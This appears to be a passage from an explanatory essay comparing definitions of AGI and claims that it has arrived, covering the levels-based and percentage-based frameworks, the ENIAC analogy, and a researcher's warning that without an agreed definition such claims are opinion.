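Legg, who suggested the name AGI, prefers to define it by levels rather than a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), he and other Google DeepMind researchers, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, rated performance separately from generality. They called a system "Emerging AGI" if it at least matches an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks, and put ChatGPT in this category. The next level, "Competent AGI", requires at least the ability of a median skilled adult at most such tasks. On this view, a weak form of AGI already existed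 in 2023.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and many others, turns this question into a percentage. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides human abilities into ten equally weighted areas based on a psychological theory of intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with storing long-term memories among the worst areas. The percentage is more precise than the AGI roadmap's rule of thumb but has the same problem, because nobody knows whether the missing 43% is the easier or the harder part. The weakness in memory agrees with what Epoch found when models replayed a board game.

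Other people think AGI has arrived or nearly has. According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, although ARC Prize had said beforehand that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others.

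Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a more careful case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared the language models of the time with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and awkward but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could do many kinds of calculation. They argued that language models are likewise already general, despite their many flaws, because they can take on tasks their developers never planned for.

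The ENIAC comparison works against the view that AGI has to be perfect, but it works less well against Goertzel. ENIAC was general in the sense that people could set it up for a new calculation, but they had to do that work themselves, which by the standards of the 2000s is the mark of a narrow system. A language model needs far less help, often just a sentence, but the *Earthborne Rangers* result suggests that it may need the same help again later.

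Wang doubts that such arguments can settle anything. In February 2026 he wrote that statements like "AGI has been achieved" are "only personal opinions" as long as researchers don't agree on what AGI is. He also warns that people often say a system has a capability when they have shown only one instance of it, not success in most cases. This is a good reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a single proof, a single set of games, or a single failed experiment.
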